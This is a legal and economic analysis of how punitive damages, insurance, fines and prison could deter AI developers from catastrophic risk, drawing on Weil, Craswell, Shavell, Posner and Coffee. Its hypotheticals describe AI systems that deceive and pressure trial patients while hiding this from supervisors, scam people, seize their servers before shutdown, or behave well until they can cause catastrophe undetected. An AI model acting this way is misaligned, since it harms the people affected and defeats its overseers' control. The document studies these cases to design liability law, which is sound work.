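Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, argues that courts can almost always deter firms by the right amount without multiplying damages by 1/p, where p is the firm's chance of being held liable. The usual argument for the multiplier assumes that p stays the same however the firm behaves. In practice, a firm that takes more care is often less likely to be sued or to lose in court, which gives it an extra reason to take care.

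In his example, a firm has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste. A precaution would cut the harm from a leak from $6 million to $5 million, which saves society $10,000 on average. The firm has the right incentive if the precaution also cuts its expected damages by $10,000.

| Chance of liability without and with the precaution | Damages | Firm's expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | Compensation only | $2,500 |
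| 25% and 25% | Four times the harm | $10,000 |
| 25% and 10% | Compensation only | $10,000 |
| 25% and 10% | Four times the harm | $40,000 |
| 25% and 10% | Harm divided by the firm's own chance of liability | $10,000 |

If the precaution lowers the chance of liability from 25% to 10%, compensation alone gives the right incentive, and a fixed multiplier of four makes the incentive four times too strong. A court can correct this by calculating a separate multiplier for each firm, but the results look perverse, because the careless firm pays $24 million for a $6 million leak while the careful firm pays $50 million for a $5 million leak. Craswell describes the careful firm's larger multiplier as a "tax" on its improvement, which cancels the reward for being harder to sue.

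Craswell's alternatives usually require smaller damages, which a firm with limited assets could more easily pay. But the best fixed multiplier is hard to calculate, because officials must estimate how the chance of liability would have changed if the firm had behaved slightly better or worse. A court can calculate a separate multiplier from only the actual harm and the firm's actual chance of liability. Craswell therefore ranks separate multipliers as the easiest to calculate and concludes that they may be the best choice in a fairly small set of cases.

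AI cases under strict liability may belong to that set. A developer could not escape liability by showing that it took care, so its chance of liability would depend less on its behaviour. Craswell also finds that, under strict liability, the multiplier gives firms the right incentive to limit how much risky activity they do, including whether a developer releases a model at all.

Setting a separate multiplier for each developer also avoids discouraging good record-keeping. Suppose that keeping detailed logs would raise a developer's chance of liability from 25% to 50%. With a fixed multiplier of four, keeping the logs would double its expected damages. A separate multiplier would fall from four to two, leaving its expected damages unchanged.

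No choice of multiplier helps with a harm that the developer couldn't pay for even once.

### Collecting for a catastrophe in advance

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages that would "pull forward" liability for harms too large for a firm to pay for into lawsuits over smaller harms. If releasing a model created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer should expect to pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. It would pay through cases where people are alive to sue and it still has money.

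Weil would charge this way for extinction, for disasters that leave no working courts, and for harms too large for any company or insurer to cover. He told AXRP that liability policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper assumed that developers could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion. He suggests courts start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proves it can buy more cover.

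His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and pressures people into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors. A few hundred patients fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been sure before release that the harm from a system that behaves this way would be so limited. Another near miss might be a system that scams people to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before its operators shut it down.

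The law already punishes some people for harm they didn't cause. As Weil points out, attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an assault that shows no intention to kill. The comparison is limited because the developer of the clinical-trial system, unlike someone who attempts murder, meant no harm to anyone.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive damages for each plaintiff as:

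S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. Courts should use the estimate that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have made when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensation.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
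- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

The first part of the formula, N × (CP ÷ CT), spreads the cost of the catastrophic risk over the smaller harms in proportion to their size. With this part alone, a developer could concentrate on whichever small harms were cheapest to prevent, even if preventing them did nothing to reduce the catastrophic risk. The last part therefore shifts the cost towards injuries that the developer could prevent only by making the system safer in general.

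Suppose a model might deceive patients or send them wrong bills, and each problem accounts for half of the expected compensable harm. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the billing errors, five-sixths of the charge is for the deception. The developer then has much more reason to investigate the deception than the billing errors.

### The price of a near miss

A hypothetical deployment shows how large these awards could be. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of harm. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, courts would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, or $10 billion if near misses were ten times as likely. These figures assume that victims always win in court. If they won half the time, the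 damages would have to double.

The formula gives the same answer. Expected compensable harm, CT, is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. The victims' compensation of $50 million is 100 times that, so their punitive damages are 100 times $1 billion, or $100 billion.

However, Weil suggests a shortcut that would make the damages too low. He expects developers to withdraw a model after its first near miss, so he thinks courts can estimate CT from the harm the model actually did. In the illustration, that would make CT $50 million and the punitive damages $1 billion. With a 1% chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for imposing a risk worth $1 billion. Courts therefore have to estimate the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe.

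The scheme can also fail because of the wealth ceiling, the most that anyone can collect from the developer. The table shows what two developers would expect to pay in punitive damages if a court could take everything they own.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed per near miss | Expected payment, developer worth $100 billion | Expected payment, developer worth $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
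| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $10 million | $175 million |

The smaller developer faces the full cost of the risk only if the chance of a near miss is at least 1%, and the larger one only if it is at least about 0.06%. When near misses are as rare as the catastrophe, punitive damages raise either developer's expected payment by no more than ordinary liability after the catastrophe would.

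A developer charged before release would need far less money, because it would pay $1 billion for certain instead of facing a 1% chance of paying $100 billion. Weil still prefers to charge developers after an accident. He argues that nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is at release, and that a tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers the same. After an accident, a court can at least examine how the model failed.

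People who suffered $50 million of harm would collect $100 billion, so Weil suggests sending part of the award to a fund for AI safety. If the fund's share were too large, developers could avoid most of the charge by settling. For example, if the fund took 99%, the plaintiffs would keep $1 billion. They might accept $2 billion to drop the case, which would save the developer $98 billion. To prevent this, the law could give the fund the same share of any settlement.

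### Catastrophes that give no warning

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, worried that punitive damages for near misses would deter too little if a dangerous model behaved well until it could do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that the damages can deter developers even if no near miss ever happens, as long as developers expect, when they release a model, that a near miss is much more likely than a catastrophe. He also thinks that some dangerous models will reveal themselves, either because their only goal is to finish their current task or because they try to seize control too early and fail.

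He accepts that this may not cover every kind of catastrophe, and that governments need other policies for disasters likely to happen without a near miss first. In the comments on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that the scheme would work badly if the people running AI companies expected warnings to be rare. That expectation could keep the scheme from deterring them even if it were wrong.

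Weil would deal with overconfident developers by requiring them to buy insurance, since an insurer would probably be more cautious. But he estimates that a policy covers at most about $10 billion, a tenth of what one near miss would cost a developer in the illustration. The insurer would have little reason to care about the other $90 billion.

The scheme also depends on developers knowing about it in time. Courts announce their rules only by deciding cases, and AI might advance too quickly for the first cases to finish. Weil therefore wants legislatures to announce the rule before the first accident.

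### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, it might add a filter that stops a model from deceiving patients but leaves the model's underlying tendency to deceive unchanged.

Weil's formula partly protects against this. If the filter halved the chance of a near miss, from 1% to 0.5%, and the court knew this, the punitive damages for each near miss would rise to $200 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages would then stay at $1 billion.

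The protection fails once the damages exceed what the developer owns. If the filter cut the chance of a near miss to 0.01%, the developer worth $1.75 trillion would expect to pay only $175 million, a saving of $825 million. Safety research that halved the risk of catastrophe would save it $500 million. If the filter and the research cost the same, the developer would save more by buying the filter.

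Weil concedes that this could happen and responds by putting heavy weight on EP, the link between preventing the small harm and preventing the large one. This helps when some near misses are closely linked to the catastrophe and others aren't. It doesn't help against a filter that prevents all of them, because the formula only divides a fixed total among the near misses that occur. In the comments on his summary, Weil describes a stricter version, where developers would owe punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The developer would then gain less from the filter, but if a filter was the cheapest precaution, the developer would pay nothing for the catastrophic risk.

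Record-keeping rules could at least stop developers from concealing near misses. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require developers to keep incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. When deciding whether a model was defective, courts would also consider whether the developer had a channel for reports of "harm or near-harm".

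### Asking a jury for the odds

The punitive damages in the illustration depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. The damages for each near miss would have to be $1 trillion if that probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 100,000. Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, notes that even for insurers, a rare risk from a new technology is more or less the same as a risk whose probability is very uncertain.

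Weil suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 10% and 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route they identify gives a minimum, since evaluators will miss some.

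The evaluators would have to ignore that an accident had happened, because the developer didn't know it would happen when it released the model. Weil told AXRP that the way a model failed can still be evidence of what the developer should have known. After hearing from hundreds of injured patients, jurors may find it hard to consider how the model failed while ignoring that the accident happened.

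State law also complicates the estimate, because in almost every state neither the estate nor the family of someone who dies can sue for what the life was worth to that person. Weil points out that this rule, taken literally, would value a quick and painless extinction at zero, since nobody would have medical bills and no relatives would survive to sue. He doubts courts would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

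In his 2024 paper on government insurance, Trout predicts that courts' estimates would be improvised and highly variable. The signal to developers would then be so unclear that they might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety work.

Weil replies that juries already put figures on things as vague as pain and suffering, after hearing experts from both sides. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate in each case, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. He adds that regulators would need to know even more than juries, because they would have to decide both how large the risk is and what developers should do about it.

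His reply about bias has two weaknesses. The mock jurors in Phoenix largely ignored the chance of detection, and near-miss cases would involve much lower probabilities than their cases did. Even unbiased errors don't cancel out when the defendant has limited wealth. Suppose the right award against a developer worth $100 billion is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so it pays only $60 billion on average.

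A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that would increase damages with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the checklist gives every item equal weight, and that courts would still have to argue over whether a system was, say, partly self-improving. He would accept a statutory formula if jurors could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone has found such a formula yet.

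### The Supreme Court's limits

The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids "grossly excessive" punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a man a new car without telling him it had been repainted. An Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's supreme court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court rejected even the lower figure, which was 500 times the compensation. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the award compares with the actual or potential harm and with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

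In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It set no strict limit but said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would be constitutional, and that the limit might be one to one where compensation is already substantial. Utah's supreme court had defended the award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This is the economic argument for the multiplier, but the US Supreme Court answered that the low chance of punishment had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs. It had been more sympathetic in *Gore*, where it said that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

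*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. A jury had awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court had halved that. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. The Court applied federal maritime law, not the Constitution, so the decision doesn't bind state courts in other kinds of cases. But its main complaint was that punitive damages are unpredictable, and awards based on the probability of an AI catastrophe would be even less predictable.

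In the illustration, punitive damages for the near miss would have to be 2,000 times the compensation. If they were capped at nine times compensation, a court could award at most $450 million in punitive damages for $50 million of harm. The developer would then expect to pay $4.5 million for a risk valued at $1 billion. If the cap were equal to compensation, it would expect to pay $500,000.

A court can sometimes compare punitive damages with the harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. If courts could count the full $10 trillion in the same way, $100 billion would look modest. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm must be to the plaintiff. It also said that a jury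 may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone who might have died in the catastrophe would be outside it.

Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he sees no way for them to do that only for AI. Trout objects that the change would therefore affect all of tort law. Weil replies that a state legislature can abolish the requirement by statute, and can do so for AI alone. He thinks a statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court, because it would give developers fair notice of what they could owe.

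A statute would help with notice, and a stated civil penalty would give courts a figure to compare with the award. But the statute would not remove the rule about people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might avoid that rule by having the state sue and collect a civil penalty for endangering the public. The Excessive Fines Clause would then apply, and the Supreme Court has not set a ratio under that clause. The clause might also apply if part of a private award went to a government safety fund, because the Court exempted private lawsuits from the clause in a case where the government took no share of the money.

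### What legislators have taken up

Weil was still promoting the idea in 2026. Harvard College (2026) announced that he would present a plan at a talk on February 27 combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Of these three measures, the main bills influenced by his work contain only strict liability.

On the same day, four members of Rhode Island's House of Representatives introduced a bill, *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It resembles a 2025 state senate bill that Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), says he helped design. The 2026 bill would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system injured someone through conduct that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal in a human. The developer would not be liable if a user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently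 caused it.

The clinical-trial system would probably meet this test, since a human recruiter who deceived patients in the same way could be sued. But the bill doesn't mention punitive damages, so the patients would still have to prove malice or recklessness to get more than compensation. In the illustration, the developer's expected payment would be $500,000.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would not cover most near misses, because its strict liability applies only when the harm is catastrophic. Its product liability bill covers smaller harms but does not provide for punitive damages. California's SB 53 is even further from this approach. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that its drafters deliberately played down liability, and that its $1 million limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people.

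Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He agreed that existing law deters very large harms poorly but said that punitive damages could correct this.

Weil told AXRP that when legislatures change injury law, they almost always make it harder to sue, and that many of the state legislators he talks to are afraid of opposing the technology lobby. He wants his proposal ready for when politicians are considering bans or pauses, because making firms pay for the risk would then seem milder.

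## Deciding when prison is worth its cost

Insurance, shared liability and punitive damages all collect money, so none of them can add to the threat once the money runs out. If the expected penalty is still too small, the state can threaten the people who run the developer with prison. The proof that fines come first shows only the order of the two penalties, so the state still has to decide whether any prison term is worth adding and how long it should be.

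### When money is not enough

*Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) sets out five factors that bear on whether prison is worth its cost. The offender's assets, the chance of escaping punishment, and the private gain from the act determine whether the fine needed to deter the offender is more than they own. The chance that the act does harm and the size of that harm determine whether the extra deterrence justifies using prison.

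In his 2003 account, Shavell had mainly street crime in mind, and he worked out what would happen if murder carried only a fine. The median American family headed by someone under 35 was worth about $9,000, and roughly 42% of reported murders led to prison, so a young murderer with that wealth could expect to lose at most $3,780. He thought companies, by contrast, usually own enough for monetary penalties to deter them tolerably well, even from leaving out a product warning when the omission kills several people.

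A developer of advanced AI only partly fits either description. A company worth $1.75 trillion has far more assets than a murderer, but it could pay for only 12% of the harm from a million deaths. In the earlier illustration, its chance of punishment after a disaster was 31.5%, higher than the roughly 8% chance that a reported theft leads to prison. But the illustration assumed a civil case, and a criminal conviction is harder to win.

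The gain is unusually large. A careless person normally saves only the effort of a precaution, such as clearing away oily rags that could catch fire. The developer that skips four weeks of tests saves $2 billion, and winning a race to market might be worth $50 billion.

The low chance of harm counts against prison. Someone who sets out to murder will often succeed, while skipping the tests makes a catastrophe only 0.1 percentage points more likely. But the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, so skipping the tests still adds $10 billion of expected harm. Existing sentences also seem to follow the size of the harm. *Are Fines and Prison Terms Used Efficiently?* (Waldfogel, 1995) found that prison terms for federal fraud offenders rose strongly with the harm the offenders did.

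These factors make a case for prison only where the state can't deter the developer with financial penalties. A fine for skipping the tests could deter the $1.75 trillion developer as long as its chance of punishment was above 0.11%. If a statute caps that fine at $1 million, the legislature should raise the cap before considering prison. The case for prison is stronger for the $100 billion developer that stands to gain more than $50 billion and has a 50% chance of escaping punishment.

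### Why punish a person as well as the firm

A prison sentence falls on a person, whose wealth and gain from the act differ from the firm's. The state therefore has to repeat the calculation for that person, because a penalty that is minor for the firm might ruin them, or a bonus the firm could easily afford might tempt them.

Punishing employees may be necessary even if the firm already pays for the harm, because the firm's own discipline may be too weak. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give an example in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. An employee can lower the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which requires effort the employee values at $2,000. Care would reduce expected harm by $15,000, so the firm wants the employee to take it, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold about $32,000 in wages. Taking care makes that loss three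 percentage points less likely, which is worth only about $970 to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care.

If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, taking care is worth about $4,000 to the employee, who therefore does it. The firm must pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but it saves more than that by having fewer accidents to pay for. Its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $37,000 if the state deducts the employee's fine from what the firm owes.

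The state can collect more than an employer can because it can jail people who don't pay. Somebody facing jail will borrow from friends and relatives to pay a fine, a reason to borrow that somebody who loses an ordinary lawsuit doesn't have. The threat of prison can therefore raise the wealth ceiling even if nobody goes to prison.

Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that making the firm pay more than the harm would not help, because it is already doing everything it can to control its employees. This assumes that the firm can pay for the harm. A developer that might cause a catastrophe bears only part of the expected harm, so it may want its employees to take the risk and may reward them for it. The case for punishing individuals is stronger in this case than in the model, but the firm may also work against the penalty.

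### An executive with $50 million to gain

Suppose the executive who decides whether to skip the tests owns $100 million, would gain $50 million by skipping them, and would pay $50 million to avoid ten years in prison. For this executive, a fine that takes everything, together with a ten-year prison sentence, is as bad as losing $150 million.

| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty, fine only | Expected penalty, fine and ten years |
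|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $15 million |
| 25% | $25 million | $37.5 million |
| 40% | $40 million | $60 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $90 million |

At a 10% chance of punishment, the greatest expected penalty is $15 million, so the executive skips the tests. A fine alone stops this executive only if the chance of punishment is more than one half. Adding prison lowers that threshold to one third, so the prison sentence changes the decision only when the chance is between one third and one half.

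Prison raises the maximum penalty but does not make it unlimited. If the executive stood to gain more than $150 million, even certain punishment would not deter them. The developer could easily pay a $200 million bonus out of the $2 billion it saves by skipping the tests.

If a founder worth $10 billion would pay $50 million to avoid ten years in prison, adding that sentence to the largest possible fine raises the total penalty by only 0.5%. A billionaire would probably pay much more than $50 million to stay free, but nobody knows how much.

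These figures assume that the state punishes the executive for skipping the tests. If it punished only after a catastrophe, which skipping the tests makes only 0.1 percentage points more likely, the executive's expected penalty for skipping them would rise by at most $150,000, so the threat of prison would deter almost nothing. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, defends punishing failed attempts on similar grounds. Punishing attempts raises the penalty an offender can expect for trying to commit the crime, so the state can rely less on heavier penalties for completed crimes. Shavell makes the same point about punishing a gunman who misses.

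### Why longer sentences add less and less

Ten years at $5 million a year come to $50 million only if the executive cares about the tenth year as much as the first. If the executive instead discounts future losses at 10% a year, the same sentence is a smaller threat:

| Sentence | Loss in today's money | Chance of punishment needed, with a fine of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% |
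| 10 years | $31 million | 38% |
| 20 years | $43 million | 35% |
| 40 years | $49 million | 34% |

For this executive, even a 40-year sentence is a slightly smaller threat than a 10-year sentence would be without discounting. Doubling the sentence from 10 years to 20 adds only $12 million to the threat.

The stigma of prison has a similar effect. Shavell gives the example of a person for whom the first year in prison is as bad as losing 100 and the second as bad as losing 50. For this person, a 50% chance of a two-year sentence is an average loss of 75, compared with 100 for a certain one-year sentence. The state would deter such a person better by convicting more often and imposing shorter sentences. The same may well be true of an executive with a reputation to lose.

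### Choosing the length of the sentence

When a state lengthens a sentence, some people stop offending, and those who carry on cost more to punish. Polinsky and Shavell showed in their 1984 paper that the best sentence balances the two. If D is the number of people an extra year deters and N is the number who still offend, the state should keep adding time as long as:

D × (h − g + p(a + b)x) > N × p(a + b)

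The left side is the benefit of adding a year to the sentence. For each person deterred, society avoids the harm, h, but loses the gain that person would have made, g. It also avoids the expected cost of imprisoning them for x years. The right side is the expected cost of the added year for everyone who still offends.

Suppose 40 managers at different firms could each skip a safety check, and each skipped check would do $10 million of expected harm. Each manager owns $1 million, would have a 50% chance of being punished for skipping the check, and would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison. The public pays $50,000 a year to hold a prisoner. Twenty of the managers would gain just under $1 million each by skipping the check, one would gain just under $1.5 million, and the other 19 would gain $8 million each. The fine for any of them is the manager's whole $1 million.

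| Prison term | Managers who skip the check | Harm minus gains | Expected cost of prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $226.5 million | $0 | $226.5 million |
| 2 years | 20 | $46.5 million | $11 million | $57.5 million |
| 4 years | 19 | $38 million | $20.9 million | $58.9 million |
| 20 years | 19 | $38 million | $104.5 million | $142.5 million |

Two years is the best of these sentences. Raising it to four years deters one more manager and saves about $9 million, but the extra two years for the other 19 cost about $10.5 million. A 20-year sentence deters nobody else and costs far more.

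Most of the cost comes from punishing people who will offend whatever the penalty. Shavell illustrates this with three types of people who might commit an act that does 100 of harm. Type A gains 500 from the act, type B gains 40 and type C gains 70. Punishment is certain, and the heaviest penalty is as bad as losing 50.

If officials could tell the types apart, they would leave type A alone, because type A's act does more good than harm. They would threaten type B with a penalty of at least 40, and type B would obey. They would not punish type C, because no available penalty can stop someone who gains 70. Punishment would only add the cost of prison to the harm.

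The choice is harder if officials can't tell B from C. Announcing a lighter penalty for type C wouldn't help, because every B would claim to be a C. A penalty of 40 deters the Bs but also punishes every C. A penalty between zero and 40 is worse than none, because it punishes both types and deters neither. A penalty above 40 costs more without deterring anyone else. The best penalty is therefore either 40 or zero, depending on how many Bs and Cs there are.

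Elsewhere in the same chapter, Shavell supposes that each 1,000 of loss to a prisoner costs society 1,500 in total. At that rate, a penalty of 40 costs society 60 for each C. Deterring each B saves 60, which is the harm of 100 minus the gain of 40. The threat is worth making only if Bs outnumber Cs, and otherwise the best prison term is zero.

When the harm could be catastrophic, the threat of prison needs to deter far less often to be justified. Ten years in prison for the executive with $50 million to gain would cost society about $50.5 million, most of it the executive's own loss. With a 35% chance of punishment, the expected cost is about $18 million for each executive who skips the tests despite the threat. Each executive who runs the tests because of the threat saves society $8 billion, the expected harm minus the cost of testing. The benefits therefore exceed the costs if the threat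 deters at least one executive for every 450 it fails to deter. This makes the cost of prison a weak reason not to use it against conduct this dangerous. The more serious doubts are whether the threat would deter anyone and what else it would discourage.

### Why prison should require fault

A state can fine people for harm regardless of how careful they were, because a fine uses up almost no resources. If type A gains 500 from an act, pays a fine of 100 for the harm and keeps 400, almost nothing is wasted. If the state applied the same rule with prison, type A would still commit the act, because the penalty could be at most 50, and society would spend 75 to punish someone for doing more good than harm.

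If courts punish only people at fault, they can leave type A alone. *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) shows that if courts had perfect information, the best system would never impose costly penalties such as prison, because the threat of them would deter everyone who could be deterred. Real courts make mistakes, so some people do go to prison.

A fault rule also gets more care from employees for the same threatened penalty, because someone who meets the standard avoids the penalty entirely, while under strict liability greater care only makes it less likely. Polinsky and Shavell recommend combining the two rules, so that the firm pays for all the harm it causes and its employees face fines or prison only if they were careless. The firm's liability keeps the price of its product in line with the harm, which penalties on employees alone would not do,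 since employees who meet the standard pay nothing.

Under this approach, an AI developer would pay for any harm its model does, even if it ran every test, but its executives would risk prison only if they skipped tests they were supposed to run. Courts would need to know which tests those were, and that is still uncertain for advanced AI.

### Posner and Coffee on white-collar prison

Richard Posner, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, argued in 1980 that white-collar criminals should pay fines instead of going to prison, because a fine would deter them just as well and cost less. Polinsky and Shavell cite his article as a forceful argument for fines.

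His argument works well when the offender can pay. If an executive worth $100 million could gain $5 million from a fraud and had a 10% chance of punishment, a fine just above $50 million would be enough to deter the fraud, and a prison term would only add cost. The argument fails when the necessary fine is more than the offender owns. Five years later, Posner himself used this problem to explain much of criminal law. He argued that the state needs prison because the damages needed to deter crime so often exceed what offenders can pay.

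Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, replied that fines are an inefficient way to deter crime within organisations, and that the state should focus on the individual who makes the decision. His 1981 article explains that a manager who wants a promotion or fears losing the job may break the law even when it is against the firm's interest. In Coffee's example, a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high for the firm. But if a manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target, the crime may look like the safer choice.

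Prison can change that choice. Suppose the manager's job is worth $1 million to them, and they would lose it if caught. Obeying the law then costs them $500,000 on average and breaking it costs $400,000, so they break it. If they would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison, any sentence longer than six months makes obeying the better choice. A larger fine on the firm would help only if it led the firm to change its targets or watch its managers more closely.

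But Coffee also gives reasons to doubt that managers would weigh the threat correctly. In role-playing experiments, businesspeople took larger risks when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. Engineers devoted to a project may also suppress bad safety findings out of loyalty to their team. Both problems seem plausible at an AI developer racing to release a model.

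Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue firms as well as individuals. Prosecutors can use the same evidence against a firm and its managers, often at the same trial, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others in return for leniency. Coffee (2022) also favours non-criminal penalties for the whole senior management team of a convicted company, because senior executives are much harder to identify and convict.

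A state could follow both Posner's case for fines and Coffee's case for punishing individuals by fining executives personally and using prison only when they can't pay the full fine. The state would have to stop the firm from reimbursing them, at least when the firm faces less than the full cost of the harm.

### Keeping dangerous people out

Prison also stops people from doing harm while they are inside, which economists call incapacitation. It works even on people whom no penalty can deter, so it gives the state a possible reason to imprison Shavell's type C. According to Shavell, the state should hold someone for as long as the harm they are expected to do in a year of freedom exceeds the cost of a year in prison. The chance of catching them doesn't affect this calculation, although it matters a great deal for deterrence.

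Prison would easily be worth its cost for an executive who would otherwise keep skipping tests on powerful models. But the state could prevent the same harm more cheaply by banning the executive from running an AI company, just as it takes away a dangerous driver's licence. Neither prison nor a ban would stop the firm from appointing someone else who made the same choices, so a court might also have to order the firm to take the model offline.

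Some other penalties may deter more per dollar than prison. Shavell suggests home confinement with electronic monitoring for offenders who care a lot about their freedom of movement, and publishing the names of those who care a lot about their reputation. He thinks the state should use whichever penalty causes the offender the most loss per dollar it costs society. By that measure, a public conviction and a ban might rank ahead of a long prison sentence for a well-known executive.

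### Proposals for criminal liability in AI

Besides the bipartisan Senate plan of 2026, American politicians have proposed several kinds of criminal liability for AI, but the main state safety laws rely on civil penalties.

An early version of SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, required developers in 2024 to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied. Critics said this could send developers to prison, and the bill's sponsor replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before the legislature passed it. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. SB 53, which became law the following year, has no prison terms.

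A bill introduced in Tennessee in December 2025 went much further. It would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, or even to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation.

The perjury provision is closer to what the economic analysis recommends. It would have punished a lie about safety whether or not a catastrophe followed, and an executive could avoid the penalty by telling the truth. The Tennessee bill also punished an act instead of a harm, but it covered conduct that many users value. Posner thought penalties as costly as prison suit most crimes partly because the conduct is socially worthless. That reason applies to lying about a test but not to building a chatbot that comforts people.

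### Proving a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In Shavell's definition, people intend a result if they want it and act in a way they believe makes it more likely. Criminal law traditionally also counts a result that people don't want but know to be highly probable. An executive who releases a model after skipping its tests does not want a catastrophe and probably thinks one very unlikely, so a prosecutor could not prove intent under either definition.

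Courts sometimes convict people who did not intend harm. Shavell notes, for example, that knowingly leaving a live wire where children are playing may be manslaughter if a child dies. But the danger from a live wire is obvious, while experts disagree about the danger from a new AI model.

Coffee thought intent was especially hard to prove in safety cases. Companies that secretly fix prices leave little doubt about what they were doing once they are exposed. Safety violations involve judgment, and the people involved can convince themselves that they are doing nothing wrong. Prosecutors had recently failed to convict Ford for allegedly not correcting known defects in its Pinto car.

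This difficulty lowers the chance of punishment, which may already be too low. In the earlier illustration, audits and whistleblowers together exposed 44% of developers that skipped the tests. If every exposure led to a conviction, that would deter the executive with $50 million to gain. If prosecutors could prove a guilty mind in only 70% of those cases, the chance of punishment would fall to 31%, and the executive would skip the tests. Adding customer reports, which raised the chance of exposure to about 55%, would bring the chance of punishment to 39%.

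A legislature can make the proof easier by choosing a narrower crime, such as knowingly skipping a required test or lying about it. A prosecutor would then not have to show that an executive foresaw a catastrophe. Senior executives could still say that nobody told them. Coffee describes companies in which headquarters sets profit targets and leaves the methods to middle managers, who filter what they report upwards. Requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the tests took place would make that defence harder, although the executive could still claim to have relied on a false report.

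Shavell says the law often treats a firm's cover-up of a violation as criminal even if the firm meant no serious harm, and he justifies this because concealment makes the violation harder to deter. Deleting test records may also be better evidence of a guilty mind than skipping the tests.

### Frightening people away from useful work

Many people in the AI industry would object that the threat of prison would drive away careful developers along with reckless ones. Polinsky and Shavell accept that legal mistakes can have this effect. Employees who might be wrongly convicted may take too many precautions or avoid work that would benefit both the firm and society, especially if they are risk-averse.

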